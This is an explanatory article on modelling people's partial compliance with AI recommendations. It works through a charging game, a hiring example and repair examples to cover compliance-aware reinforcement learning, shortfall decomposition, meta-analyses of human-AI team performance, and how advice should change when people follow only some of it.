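# Modelling how people respond to AI recommendations: the human as part of the decision policy

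## Recommendations, decisions and outcomes: the basic set-up

Many AI systems recommend actions but leave people to carry them out. For example, a navigation app suggests a route and the driver decides whether to follow it, or a hiring tool scores an applicant and a manager decides whether to make an offer. The rule behind the actual decisions therefore depends on both the AI's advice and how the person responds to it. Researchers in operations, economics and machine learning model this joint rule, often by adding a person to the mathematics of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from the rewards that follow its actions.

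### One stop on one trip

*Precise or Broad?*, by Blaettchen and Sinchaisri, uses an online game that contains most parts of the basic set-up. The player drives an electric car along a highway and tries to reach the destination in as few in-game minutes as possible. At each stop, the player sees the car's charge, the length of the next stretch and the range of possible traffic delays, then either drives on or leaves the highway to charge. Each percentage point of charge powers one minute of driving. Leaving the highway adds a fixed 30 minutes, and each extra point of charge takes longer to add as the battery fills. After the player decides, the game draws a traffic delay at random. A car that runs out of charge loses 300 minutes and arrives at the next stop empty.

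In some rounds the screen also shows advice that a program computed in advance. On the shorter map the car starts with an empty battery. *Managing Human Agents with Compliance-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, in which McLaughlin and Sinchaisri reanalysed the game's data, gives the best first move as charging to 28%, enough for the next two stretches in the worst traffic. Players without advice charged to 38% on average. If the screen shows a recommendation of 28% and the driver charges to 38% anyway, the action is 38%, and the outcome (time at the charger, charge left at the next stop) follows from that action.

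The standard description of such a task is a Markov decision process. It has these parts:

- The state, s, holds whatever about the present situation matters for what comes next. In the game that is the stop and the level of charge.
- The action, a, is what someone does there: drive on, or charge by some amount.
- The transition probabilities, P(s′ | s, a), give the chance of each next state s′. Traffic makes them uncertain. "Markov" means that they depend only on the present state and action, and not on how the car got there.
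- The reward, r, scores each step. In the game it is minus the minutes used, so higher is better.
- A policy, π(a | s), gives the probability of each action in each state.

Two functions measure how good a policy is. The value function, V(s), is the expected total reward from state s onwards under the policy. The action-value function, Q(s, a), is the expected total reward from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. So Q(s, a) is the expected reward of the next step plus the expected V of the next state, and V(s) is the average of Q(s, a) over the actions the policy might take.

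The immediate reward can mislead because it leaves out an action's later effects, which Q includes. By the game's charging formula, charging an empty battery to 28% takes 35 minutes and charging it to 38% takes 56, so the stubborn driver spends 21 more minutes at this stop. The extra ten percentage points are still in the battery at the next charging stop, where they save 7 minutes, so the two actions differ in Q by 14 minutes if traffic is at its worst and the driver plays perfectly from then on.

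An optimal policy picks an action with the highest Q in every state. For a trip with a few stops, a computer can find this policy by working backwards from the destination, where V is zero. Tasks without a fixed end need a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards so that their sum stays finite. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, 2022) uses a discount factor.

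In reinforcement learning, the learner does not know the transition probabilities or rewards at the start. It tries actions, observes what follows and improves its policy. The standard form assumes that the action the learner chooses is the action taken, so if the program picks 28%, the car charges to 28%. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet observe that most recommendation algorithms inherit this assumption, since their designers solve for the best decisions and then present them as advice. The assumption fails at the first stop in the game, where the driver charges to 38% instead of following the recommendation. The time spent charging is then evidence about charging to 38%, not about charging to the recommended level.

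### Terms for the advice and the response

Let m stand for the recommendation, with m = ∅ when the AI gives none. The *recommendation policy*, μ(m | s), is the AI's rule for what, if anything, to recommend in each situation. For example, the AI might recommend a charging target at the first stop and nothing near the destination, where most choices are about equally good.

The *baseline policy*, π₀(a | s), is what the person would do in each situation without a recommendation, such as charging to about 38% at the first stop. The *response function*, h(a | s, m, e), is the probability that the person takes each action a, given the situation s, the recommendation m and their experience so far e. A driver who reads "28%" might charge to 28% with probability 0.7 and to 38% with probability 0.3, and might trust later recommendations less after following one and running out of charge.

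Combining the recommendation policy with the response function gives the *assisted policy*, the rule that determines the actions actually taken. If the AI always recommends 28% at the first stop, the assisted policy there is that driver's 70–30 split. The *environment dynamics* describe how these actions lead to outcomes and new situations, for example when traffic drains the battery.

*A Framework for Effective AI Recommendations in Cyber-Physical-Human Systems* (Dave, Bang and Malikopoulos, 2024) likewise gives the recommended and implemented actions separate symbols. Its example is a driver who receives route advice from a traffic-management system. The driver may deviate from this advice because they interpret the situation differently, have other aims or restrictions, or trust their own judgement more than an algorithm's.

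Hiring, unlike the charging game, involves *private information*, which is what the person knows about a case and the AI does not. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) models software that turns an applicant's data into "hire", "don't hire" or no recommendation. A manager who has also talked to the applicant then decides. The manager's private information is whatever they learned from that conversation that is not in the data.

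The *automation benchmark* is the rule that would be best if the AI's choices were final. If a good worker is worth 1 to the firm and hiring costs c, the benchmark is to hire whenever the predicted probability that the worker is good is at least c. In the charging game, no driver can beat the benchmark on average, because the program has all the information the driver has. A manager with private information can beat it by overriding the software in the right cases.

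A response is *endogenous* when it depends on the recommendation policy itself. If the software recommended hiring every applicant, for instance, a manager would have little reason to treat a "hire" recommendation as informative. The absence of a recommendation can also be informative. McLaughlin and Spiess distinguish the decision a manager makes when the software gives no advice on one applicant from the decision the same manager would make with no software at all. A manager who knows that the software usually flags strong applicants may think less of an applicant it doesn't flag.

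The *exclusion restriction* is the assumption that a recommendation affects outcomes only through the action the person takes. It holds in the charging game, where the clock depends on the charge and the traffic, not on the advice shown on the screen. It fails if a manager puts less effort into training a new worker because the software recommended the hire. *Identification* means that unlimited data of a given kind would be enough to work out a quantity under stated assumptions. If every driver in a database received advice on every trip, even a billion trips would not by themselves reveal the baseline policy.

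### Following advice and agreeing with it

*Compliance*, which some papers call adherence, means taking the recommended action because the AI recommended it. *Agreement* also includes cases where the person would have chosen that action anyway. Suppose 60% of managers would hire a certain applicant unaided, but 80% do so after a "hire" recommendation, so agreement is 80%. If the recommendation deterred nobody from hiring, it changed the decisions of 20 in every 100 managers, half of the 40 who would otherwise have said no. A designer who treats the 80% as the effect of the advice will greatly overestimate that effect.

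McLaughlin and Spiess make the distinction exact by considering what the same manager would do under each possible recommendation. A manager who would hire this applicant whatever the software recommended is ignoring it, even when the decision matches the recommendation. A manager who would hire on "hire" and reject on "don't hire" is complying. If the software recommends "hire", both managers hire, and we can't tell them apart from that one decision because the database doesn't record what they would have done under the other recommendation.

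Published "compliance rates" therefore need careful reading. McLaughlin and Sinchaisri count a driver as compliant when the chosen action adds at most 5 minutes compared with the optimal one. By that measure, drivers with exact numerical advice complied 82% of the time. But the same drivers "complied" 52% of the time in a later round on a familiar map, after the advice had stopped. The measure tracks agreement with the optimal policy, some of which comes from the drivers' own judgement or from what they have learned.

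### How people with AI advice perform

People often don't follow AI recommendations, so leaving them out of the model can do harm. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet cite a field experiment by Kesavan and Kushwaha at a car-parts retailer, where merchants overrode a data-driven tool 71.24% of the time and profitability fell by 5.77%. The overrides raised profitability for products whose sales were still growing, for which the tool had little historical data, but lowered it for products in decline.

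The main source of evidence across many tasks is a meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of other studies. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) registered their plan in advance, found 5,126 papers from January 2020 to June 2023 and kept 74. Each had to report how well people did alone, the AI did alone and the two did together. These papers contained 106 experiments and yielded 370 effect sizes, measured as Hedges' g. This is the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of the scores, with a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

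People working with AI did better than people working alone (g = 0.64, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74), but worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone (g = −0.23, −0.39 to −0.07). The loss occurred in decision tasks, where people choose from a fixed set of options (g = −0.27). In tasks of creating open-ended content, the estimate was positive (g = 0.19), but it is based on only 34 effect sizes and the true effect could be zero. The difference between the two kinds of task is statistically significant. In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, so these results are mostly about how people respond to AI advice.

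People and AI together did better than either alone when people were more accurate than the AI to begin with (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments by Cabrera and others, which used the same interface and the same AI accuracy (73%) on different tasks. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI. At classifying birds, they scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI.

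Someone who took the AI's answer on a random 78% of the reviews, and their own on the rest, would also score 69%. Random mixing can't explain the bird result, because mixing 73% and 81% never gives more than 81%. To reach 90%, people must have relied on the AI more in the cases where it was right and they were wrong. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the advice. This is a hypothesis, but it fits both results, and it means that a model with one fixed rate of compliance would miss the selective reliance that made people accurate at classifying birds.

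The average of −0.23 predicts little about any particular system, because about 98% of the variation among the results reflects real differences between experiments and not sampling error. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on human oversight of AI, reports that the meta-analysis found no overall effect when restricted to studies from 2022–23. Participants also had little chance to learn. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) found that only 10 of the same 74 studies had any condition that told participants the right answer afterwards. Results leaned positive with such feedback (g = 0.12) and negative without it (g = −0.17). Neither figure is clearly different from zero, and no study varied the feedback experimentally, so the comparison is only suggestive.

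*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeats the analysis for generative AI and finds the same pattern. AI agents did the searching, screening and data extraction. The October 2026 run covers 420 papers and 1,955 effect sizes, almost all from studies outside the earlier pool. People with AI again outperformed people alone (g = 0.53) but fell short of the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18). Only 171 effect sizes support the second comparison, because most experimenters never tested the AI by itself, and dropping outliers shrinks the loss to −0.20. Humans checked the agents' work on only 30 papers per stage.

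*From Tool to Teammate* reports a trial in which 70 clinicians worked on diagnostic cases. Those using traditional resources averaged 75%. Those working with a custom GPT system averaged 85% when the system gave its opinion first and 82% when they gave theirs first. The AI alone scored 90%, which was not statistically significantly different from the assisted clinicians' scores.

Whether a hospital should care about the 75% or the 90% depends on whether it is free to run the AI alone. Where law, ethics or safety requires a human decision, it is not, and the relevant figure is the gain over unaided people, as Vaccaro and colleagues point out. The AI's solo score then indicates how much good advice may be going unused. The hospital can improve the assisted policy by using a more accurate model or by changing what the AI recommends and when. The second approach requires knowing how people respond.

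## Placing the human in the environment or in the policy

A designer who wants to use knowledge of how people respond first has to decide where the person goes in the mathematics. The person can be part of the environment, like the traffic in the charging game. The person's response can also be part of the policy, as a step between the recommendation and the action. Or the person can be a second agent with their own goals. This choice determines what data the designer needs and which changes the model can predict.

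### Three models of one decision

The *composite model* puts the person in the environment. A recommendation m goes in, a next state s′ comes out, and the model leaves out what happens in between. Its transition probability is an average over the actions people might take:

P̄(s′ | s, m) = Σₐ h(a | s, m) P(s′ | s, a)

The formula omits the person's experience e to keep it short. If the driver follows a recommendation of 28% with probability 0.7 and otherwise charges to 38%, the chance of reaching the next stop with, say, 10% left is 0.7 times the chance after charging to 28% plus 0.3 times the chance after charging to 38%. Rewards average in the same way. *Learning to Make Adherence-Aware Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses this sum to describe the problem from the machine's side. The result is an ordinary Markov decision process in which recommendations take the place of actions,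 so any standard reinforcement-learning program can run on it.

The *separated model* keeps the response function h and the environment dynamics P apart. The designer estimates them separately and combines them only when planning. In this model, h is part of the policy because it turns the recommendation policy into the assisted policy, which then acts on the environment like any other policy.

The response function can be elaborate. Dave and colleagues give the person a hidden internal state, which might include their self-confidence, their openness to AI advice and their reading of the situation. This state changes after each recommendation and each new observation. The AI can't observe it directly, so it keeps one probability distribution over the person's state and another over the state of the road or machine.

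In the *two-agent model*, the person's response follows from what they want and believe. *Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Collaboration via Probabilistic Intent Inference* (Lin, Ghoreishi and colleagues, 2025) models a person and an AI who share a list of subtasks. The AI acts alongside the person instead of advising, and infers which subtask the person is pursuing from where they go. The person makes the best move for that subtask with probability q and otherwise picks any of the available moves at random. With q = 0.8 and four possible moves, the best move has probability 0.85 and each of the others 0.05. If two subtasks seem equally likely and the person takes a step that is best only for the first, the probability of the first rises to 0.85/(0.85 + 0.05), or about 94%.

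That person has goals but doesn't plan around the AI. *Who Should Do What?* goes further by modelling a person who prefers to avoid effort and adjusts it to the AI's accuracy. The aim is to find a Nash equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing its behaviour alone. Suppose, for example, that saving the effort of checking one AI answer is worth 1 to a reviewer and catching an error is worth 20. If the AI errs 10% of the time, a check is worth 2 on average, so the reviewer checks everything. If the error rate falls to 4%, a check is worth only 0.8, so the reviewer stops checking and 4% of answers go out wrong, where none did before. A response function fitted to the old AI would predict that the reviewer still checks everything.

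The boundaries between the models depend partly on how the designer represents the person. Adding the person's goals and beliefs to the state can turn a two-agent model back into a composite one with a much larger state. Lin and colleagues do something close to this. Their AI can't observe the person's actions, so they average a model of the person's policy into the transition probabilities. In practice, the models differ in which parts the designer can estimate, inspect and replace separately.

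### What happens when the interface improves

Suppose an app advises technicians on repairs. Method a has an average payoff of 10 and method b has an average payoff of 4. Technicians advised to use a follow the advice 70% of the time and otherwise use b, so the average payoff of that advice is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 = 8.2. The company then redesigns the screen, and the rate rises to 90%. Given the new rate, the separated model predicts 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4 without new payoff data, because the payoffs of the two methods haven't changed. The composite learner stores only the 8.2 for this advice, which is now out of date, so it has to collect payoffs again.

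"At once" assumes that someone has already measured the 90%. A short trial that records which method technicians use can do this without payoff data. Suppose that the payoffs of individual repairs vary around each method's average with a standard deviation of 20. To estimate the new value of the advice with a standard error of 0.3, the separated learner needs about 36 choices, provided it already has accurate averages for a and b. The composite learner needs about 4,500 payoffs. This advantage disappears if the payoffs aren't noisy, because when a always pays exactly 10 and b exactly 4, each payoff reveals which method the technician used.

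Nobody can recover the parts from the composite number, either. If a yielded 9, b yielded 5 and 80% of technicians used a, the advice would also be worth 8.2, but a rise to 90% would increase its value to only 8.6.

### Compliance-Aware Reinforcement Learning

McLaughlin and Sinchaisri develop the separated model into a framework that they call Compliance-Aware Reinforcement Learning. Each decision in it has four steps:

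1. The AI sends a recommendation m or stays silent (m = ∅).
2. The person forms an intention, a₀, drawn from the baseline policy π₀.
3. If there is a recommendation, the person switches to it with probability ψ(m | s, a₀), which is the *compliance function*. Otherwise the person does a₀.
4. The environment responds to the action taken.

Both π₀ and ψ may depend on the whole history of earlier recommendations, actions and outcomes, so the framework can represent people who gain or lose trust.

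Suppose 40% of technicians would use method a unaided. The other 60% intend to use b, and half of them must switch for the total using a to reach 70%, so ψ(a | b) = 0.5. Only those who switch are complying with the recommendation, because the first 40% already agreed with it. After the redesign, 50 of every 60 technicians who intend to use b switch, so ψ(a | b) is about 0.83.

Papers that seem to share a parameter can therefore give it different values. Chen and colleagues define a person's adherence level as the probability of taking the advised action, which is 0.7 here. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet define it as the weight θ on the advice in a mixture of the advice and the baseline policy. Here θ is 0.5, because 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7. A designer who put the first paper's 0.7 into the second paper's formula would predict that 82% of technicians use a.

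The four steps lead to a formula for the assisted policy. Leaving out s, it is:

π_assisted(a) = π₀(a) + Σₐ′ [ μ(a) π₀(a′) ψ(a | a′) − μ(a′) π₀(a) ψ(a′ | a) ]

The formula starts with the share of people who intended a, adds those who intended another action a′ but switched when the app recommended a, and subtracts those who intended a but switched when it recommended a′. If the app always recommends a, the formula gives 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7. If the app makes no recommendation, both terms in the bracket are zero and the baseline policy remains.

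The formula assumes that a recommendation can only make the recommended action more likely and every other action less likely, which McLaughlin and Sinchaisri call monotonicity. This rules out people who do the opposite of what a computer tells them. It also rules out people who compromise, such as a driver who intends to charge to 38%, sees a recommendation of 28% and settles on 33%. The general response function h allows both behaviours.

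Under monotonicity, recommending the best action can't do any harm at that step, because it only moves people towards that action. Silence is better only if it improves later responses, for instance because people who get fewer needless messages attend more closely to the important ones. Chen and colleagues give the AI a more direct reason to stay silent by imposing a penalty, β, for each piece of advice. The AI then speaks only where advising from that point on is worth at least β more than staying silent to the end.

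The assisted-policy formula is linear in μ. If the AI splits its time equally between two recommendation policies, the assisted policy is halfway between the ones they would produce separately. The policies that advice can produce in a given situation therefore form a convex set, meaning that advice can also produce any mixture of two of them. Each corner of the set comes from always sending the same recommendation or never sending one. Suppose half of the technicians who intend to use a would likewise switch if told to use b. Advice can then move the use of a anywhere between 20% and 70%, while direct control could set it anywhere from 0% to 100%.

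An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can search this smaller set instead of the full one. McLaughlin and Sinchaisri state that the usual performance guarantees carry over with different constants, but they don't work the constants out. The set's convexity depends on ψ staying the same when μ changes. If technicians take "use a" less seriously once the app recommends it for every repair, changing the recommendation policy changes the set.

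### The shortfall decomposition

The framework's main tool splits the total loss into a loss for each decision. Take any comparison policy π, such as the automation benchmark, with value functions V and Q. Let assisted people go through T decisions, with states s₀, s₁, …, actions aₜ and rewards rₜ. The derivation has three steps:

1. V is zero after the last decision, so V(s₀) = Σₜ [V(sₜ) − V(sₜ₊₁)]. All the terms in between cancel.
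2. Subtract the total reward that the assisted people earned from both sides. The right-hand side becomes Σₜ [V(sₜ) − (rₜ + V(sₜ₊₁))].
3. Average over everything that might happen under the assisted policy. The left-hand side is now the value of π minus the value of the assisted policy. On the right, the average of rₜ + V(sₜ₊₁) after action aₜ in state sₜ is Q(sₜ, aₜ), by the definition of Q.

The result is:

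value of π − value of the assisted policy = E[ Σₜ (V(sₜ) − Q(sₜ, aₜ)) ]

where E is the average under the assisted policy. Each term is a *shortfall*, the cost of what the person did compared with following π from that point on. The driver who charged to 38% instead of 28%, for example, had a shortfall of 14 minutes at the first stop.

The third step relies on the exclusion restriction, because Q(sₜ, aₜ) does not depend on the recommendation. The identity is standard in reinforcement learning and holds for any two policies. McLaughlin and Sinchaisri use the assisted policy as one of them.

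Suppose the technician repairs the same machine twice. Using b the first time wears the machine, which lowers the reward for a from 10 to 6 in the second repair but leaves the reward for b at 4. The best plan is to use a twice, for a total of 20. Starting with b yields at most 4 + 6 = 10, a shortfall of 10. In the second repair, choosing b instead of a reduces the reward by 6 on a good machine and by 2 on a worn one.

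If technicians use a 70% of the time in each repair, the expected shortfall is 0.3 × 10 = 3 in the first repair and 0.7 × 0.3 × 6 + 0.3 × 0.3 × 2 = 1.44 in the second. The sum, 4.44, is the difference between 20 and the 15.56 that they earn on average. About two thirds of the loss comes from the first repair. Using b there pays 6 less than a, the same difference as in a second repair on a good machine, and the wear accounts for the other 4 of the shortfall. A company that can afford to improve only one screen should improve the first.

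### Potential and efficiency

Two measures use these shortfalls to find the states where advice matters. The *potential* of a state is the expected shortfall of unaided people there, relative to the optimal policy. It equals V*(s) − Σₐ π₀(a | s) Q*(s, a), where V* and Q* are the optimal policy's value functions. *Efficiency* is the fraction of this shortfall that advice removes.

At the first repair, 60% of unaided technicians choose b, which has a shortfall of 10, so the potential is 6. Advice reduces the expected shortfall from 6 to 3, an efficiency of 50%. The redesigned screen reduces it to 1, an efficiency of 83%. On a worn machine the potential is only 1.2, so even perfect advice would gain little.

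McLaughlin and Sinchaisri call states with high potential and low efficiency "pitfalls" and suggest that designers work on these first. In the charging game, they estimate a potential of 58 minutes at the first stop and 7 minutes near the destination.

Neither measure accounts for how often people reach a state, so a rare situation with a high potential can look more urgent than it is. Weighting states by visits, as the decomposition does, fixes this. A more serious problem is that Q*, like the paper's theorem on optimal recommendations, assumes perfect decisions from the next step onwards. If people are likely to mishandle those later decisions, the action with the highest Q* may be the wrong one to aim for.

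The paper also gives an upper bound on how much is lost because the AI can only advise. The bound is (1 − ψ_min)G + ψ_min TΔ, where ψ_min is the lowest compliance probability anywhere, G is the total loss of unaided people, and Δ is the largest difference in Q* between two actions in the same state. The paper then reduces the second term by a factor that its appendix describes as heuristic. Without that factor, the bound is at least G, because TΔ is at least G, and the AI can always keep the loss down to G by saying nothing. The decomposition gives a more useful limit, since it shows that an AI that always recommends the optimal action loses at most (1 − ψ_min)TΔ, which falls to zero as compliance becomes perfect.

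### When the composite model is enough

If people's responses are stable and only the total reward matters, the composite model contains everything needed to choose the best recommendations. McLaughlin and Sinchaisri object that the model hides things a designer could change, such as how the app words its advice, but this matters only if the designer plans to change them.

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove for their mixture model that the separated and composite models lead to the same advice. They replace each action's transition probabilities and rewards with a weighted average, giving weight θ to that action and 1 − θ to what the person would do unaided. The result is an ordinary Markov decision process whose optimal policy is the best recommendation policy.

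They also show that θ doesn't have to be constant. If people's willingness to follow advice varies at random and independently from one step to the next, only its average matters. They leave open the case where random differences persist, as when half of all drivers always follow advice and the other half never do. An AI that tracks past responses can learn which kind of driver it has, but a composite model that includes only the charge and location can't represent what the AI has learned.

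The composite model also works without any record of what people did. For example, an app that recommends exercise can learn which messages precede weight loss from its users' weekly weights, even if it has no record of whether they exercised.

McLaughlin and Sinchaisri promise in their abstract to quantify the value of separation against a composite learner, but their paper contains no such comparison. Chen and colleagues do compare the two on learning speed. They count the episodes (complete runs of a task) that an algorithm needs to find advice within ε of the best, for a task with S states, A actions and H steps.

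When the environment, the rewards and the baseline policy are known and only the adherence levels must be learned, their algorithm needs on the order of H²S²A/ε² episodes. A general-purpose algorithm that estimates transition probabilities needs on the order of H³S²A/ε², which for a 20-step task is 20 times as many, ignoring constants. These are worst-case guarantees, so actual speeds may differ.

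Their algorithm initially plans as if people follow all advice, then lowers its estimates of adherence when they don't. This works because higher adherence never reduces the best achievable reward, so an optimistic estimate of adherence also gives an optimistic estimate of reward. Algorithms of this type need that optimism so that they try options they have little data on. The algorithm lost less reward while learning than EULER, a strong general-purpose algorithm, in a simulated game where a bird collects stars and avoids walls, with programs standing in for the players.

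The gain depends on knowing the environment beforehand. When the AI starts with no knowledge of the environment or the person, Chen and colleagues call the problem "no different than a generic RL problem". Their algorithm for that case estimates the composite transitions, although it also records people's actions. This probably wastes some information, since a technician who is told "use b" but chooses a still provides evidence about a.

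### What separation requires

The separated model needs a record of people's actions, but that record doesn't show who complied. Faros, Dave and Malikopoulos (2023), in *A Q-learning Approach for Adherence-Aware Recommendations*, estimate adherence by counting how often a person takes the recommended action instead of the baseline action. For this count to work, they assume that the AI knows the baseline policy and that the person, unaided, would always do the same thing in the same situation. The technicians don't fit the second assumption. Because 40% of them would use *a* without advice, the count would be 70% when only half of those who intended to use *b* had switched. McLaughlin and Sinchaisri instead estimate the baseline from cases where people got no advice.

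A single compliance rate is also not enough when people can deviate in several ways. Suppose a third repair method, c, loses 6. The advice "use a" is worth 8.2 if the 30% who ignore it all choose b, but 6.7 if they split evenly between b and c. For this reason, Ma, Bastianello and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Recommendations under Imperfect Human Compliance with Record-Level Differential Privacy*, estimate the effect of each recommendation from the full range of actions people took after it.

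Ma and colleagues give the AI the cost of every action in advance, so it can learn from logs of past recommendations and actions without data on outcomes. To obscure what individuals did, the system adds random noise to each action before the AI receives it. Ma and colleagues test the method on simulated drivers and assume that responses to recommendations did not change while the logs were collected.

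Knowing the payoffs can make some data unnecessary. Suppose only methods a and b are available, and the designer is sure that at most 30% of technicians ignore any given recommendation. Then "use a" is worth at least 8.2 and "use b" at most 5.8, so the AI can rule out "use b" without looking at any records.

The separated model also requires the exclusion restriction, which says that advice affects the payoff only through the method the person chooses. Suppose that reading the advice takes time and reduces the payoff of either method by 1. The advice is then worth 7.2, but a separated model that uses payoffs from unaided repairs still gives 8.2. The composite learner estimates the value correctly because the payoffs it averages already include this reduction.

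McLaughlin and Sinchaisri point out in a footnote that the framework also assumes the person has no private information. They add that it therefore can't properly represent people and AI complementing each other, as in the bird-classification experiment where people with AI advice did better than people or the AI alone. Dave and colleagues make a similar assumption, and their method depends on it. If a driver refused a route because they could see a blocked road that the AI couldn't, the refusal would be evidence about both the road and the driver, and the AI could no longer keep its beliefs about the two separate.

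When technicians have private information, the redesigned screen can even lower the average payoff while the separated model predicts a rise. Suppose method a pays 13 on 70% of jobs and 3 on the rest, so it still averages 10. Technicians can tell the jobs apart, but the app can't. Technicians who read "use a" use it on the good jobs and use b on the others. They earn 0.7 × 13 + 0.3 × 4 = 10.3 on average, more than the 10 that the app would earn by making every choice itself. If the new screen persuades them to use a on two thirds of the bad jobs as well, the use of a rises from 70% to 90% and the average payoff falls to 10.1. The separated model predicts a rise from 8.2 to 9.4. The composite learner would estimate both actual averages correctly once it had collected enough payoffs.

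## Choosing recommendations when people follow only some of them

Suppose the designer knows the response function, and it stays the same when the recommendation policy changes. Real responses often shift with the policy, but choosing advice is hard even when they don't. Even the obvious recommendation, the action that the automation benchmark would take, can be poor advice, and over several decisions it can be worse than no advice.

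### A single decision

Imagine that the best action pays 10, but people follow a recommendation to take it only 30% of the time, perhaps because it is laborious. A simpler action pays 8, and people follow that recommendation 80% of the time. Anyone who doesn't follow the advice does what they would have done anyway, which pays 2. The two recommendations are worth:

- best action: 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 2 = 4.4
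- simpler action: 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 2 = 6.8

So the simpler action is the better one to recommend. The gain from a recommendation is its compliance rate times the action's improvement on the baseline, which is 0.3 × 8 = 2.4 for the best action and 0.8 × 6 = 4.8 for the simpler one. Recommending the best action would be better only if people followed it more than 60% of the time.

If people followed both recommendations equally often, it would be best to recommend the better action at any rate of compliance. In a single decision like this one, low compliance changes the best advice only if it is lower for some recommendations than for others.

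This assumes that people who ignore advice do the same thing whichever advice they ignored. Ma and colleagues drop that assumption in a simulation of a driver following another car. An app recommends one of five accelerations, from −1 to 1 m/s². Accelerating at 0.5 m/s² is the best action, with a loss of 0.82 (lower is better), while holding the current speed has a loss of 0.89.

In one version, drivers follow whichever recommendation they get 45% of the time. Most of those who ignore "accelerate at 0.5", the best action, brake at 1 m/s², for a loss of 1.29, while most of those who ignore "hold your speed" accelerate at 1 m/s², for a loss of 0.89. The expected loss is 1.02 if the app recommends the best action and 0.92 if it recommends a steady speed, so it should recommend a steady speed. Once compliance exceeds about 79%, it should recommend the best action instead. Ma and colleagues invented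 these response rates, so the example shows that this can happen but is not evidence of how real drivers respond.

### Several decisions in a row

When an AI advises on several decisions in sequence, the best action for someone who always complies can be bad advice for someone who doesn't, even if they follow every recommendation equally often. Suppose there are two decisions, and the person follows each recommendation half the time. A safe first action gives a total reward of 7. A risky first action leads to a second decision, where the AI can identify the best action. The total reward is then 10 if the person follows the advice and 0 otherwise. The risky action has an expected reward of 10 for someone who always complies but 5 at 50% compliance, so the AI should recommend the safe action to this person.

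Grand-Clément and Pauphilet build this reasoning into a Markov decision process. In their mixture model, the person follows the recommendation with probability θ and the baseline policy π₀ otherwise. The value of a state under the best advice then satisfies a Bellman equation, which defines the value of each state in terms of the values of the states that may come next:

V(s) = maxₘ [ θ Q(s, m) + (1 − θ) Σₐ π₀(a | s) Q(s, a) ]

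Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + λ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

Here r(s, a) is the expected reward and λ is the discount factor. The second term in the bracket doesn't depend on the recommendation m, so the AI should still recommend the action with the highest Q. Q differs from its counterpart in ordinary reinforcement learning because V(s′) is the value of the next state to someone who will follow only a fraction θ of later advice. In the two-decision example, this lowers the risky action's Q from 10 to 5.

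A designer can therefore ignore partial adherence if actions don't affect later situations, as when a doctor treats a series of unrelated patients. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet also extend the model to cases where adherence depends on the recommended action. The best advice can then differ from the best action both because people accept some recommendations more readily than others and because they may mishandle later situations.

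Since the mixture model reduces to an ordinary Markov decision process, standard methods such as value iteration and linear programming solve this equation. Value iteration starts with V = 0 in every state, computes the right-hand side, substitutes the result for V and repeats. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most λ. The linear program has one variable for each state. At least one optimal recommendation policy always gives the same advice in the same state, so the AI doesn't need to randomise or remember the past. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet note that Shani and others studied nearly the same problem in 2019, with a program's random exploration in place of the human's departures from the advice.

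### When good decisions make harmful advice

An example from Grand-Clément and Pauphilet has a similar structure, but in this one the advice leaves people worse off than no advice would. We can read it as a doctor's choice between a familiar treatment and a new one. The familiar treatment leads to a reward of 1 in every later period. The new one gives an extra 0.1 immediately but requires a follow-up decision. The right follow-up also leads to 1 in every later period, and the wrong one leads to −1. Without advice, the doctor never uses the new treatment, and would get the follow-up wrong if they did.

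With a discount factor of 0.5, the unaided doctor earns 0.5 and a fully obedient one earns 0.55. A doctor who follows each recommendation with probability θ earns

0.5 + θ(θ − 0.95).

This is below 0.5 for every θ between 0 and 0.95, and falls to 0.27 at θ = 0.475. The advice offers a bonus of only 0.1 but leads the doctor into a situation where their habits do damage. The AI should therefore recommend the familiar treatment unless θ exceeds 0.95. (The paper's general formula for this threshold gives 0.90 here, which doesn't match its formula for the return.) As the discount factor approaches 1, the possible harm grows without limit for any θ strictly between 0 and 1.

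The same set-up can make partial adherence useful. Suppose the doctor's habitual follow-up leads to 3 in every later period, and the algorithm wrongly recommends the other follow-up. A doctor who follows about half the advice earns 0.78 on average, more than an unaided doctor (0.5) or one who follows all of it (0.55). The doctor needs the advice to try the new treatment and their own habits to finish it. This can happen only because the advice is mistaken, since no mixture of policies can beat an optimal one in this model.

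Advice that takes adherence into account can't leave people worse off, provided the model is right, because the AI can always recommend what they would do anyway. Higher adherence never reduces the value of the best advice, because the AI can get the same results with a more compliant person as with a less compliant one by sometimes recommending what that person would do anyway. The best advice changes at only a finite number of adherence levels, and once adherence is close enough to 100%, it is the same as the advice that would be best if people always followed it.

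The designer doesn't need to know θ exactly. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that if adherence is at least θ but may vary between states and over time, the advice computed for a constant θ still gives the best worst-case result. The worst that people can do with this advice is to ignore it as often as the limit allows. But if people will follow the AI in at most k states, and the designer has to prepare for the worst choice of those states, even estimating closely how well a given policy would do is NP-hard, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist.

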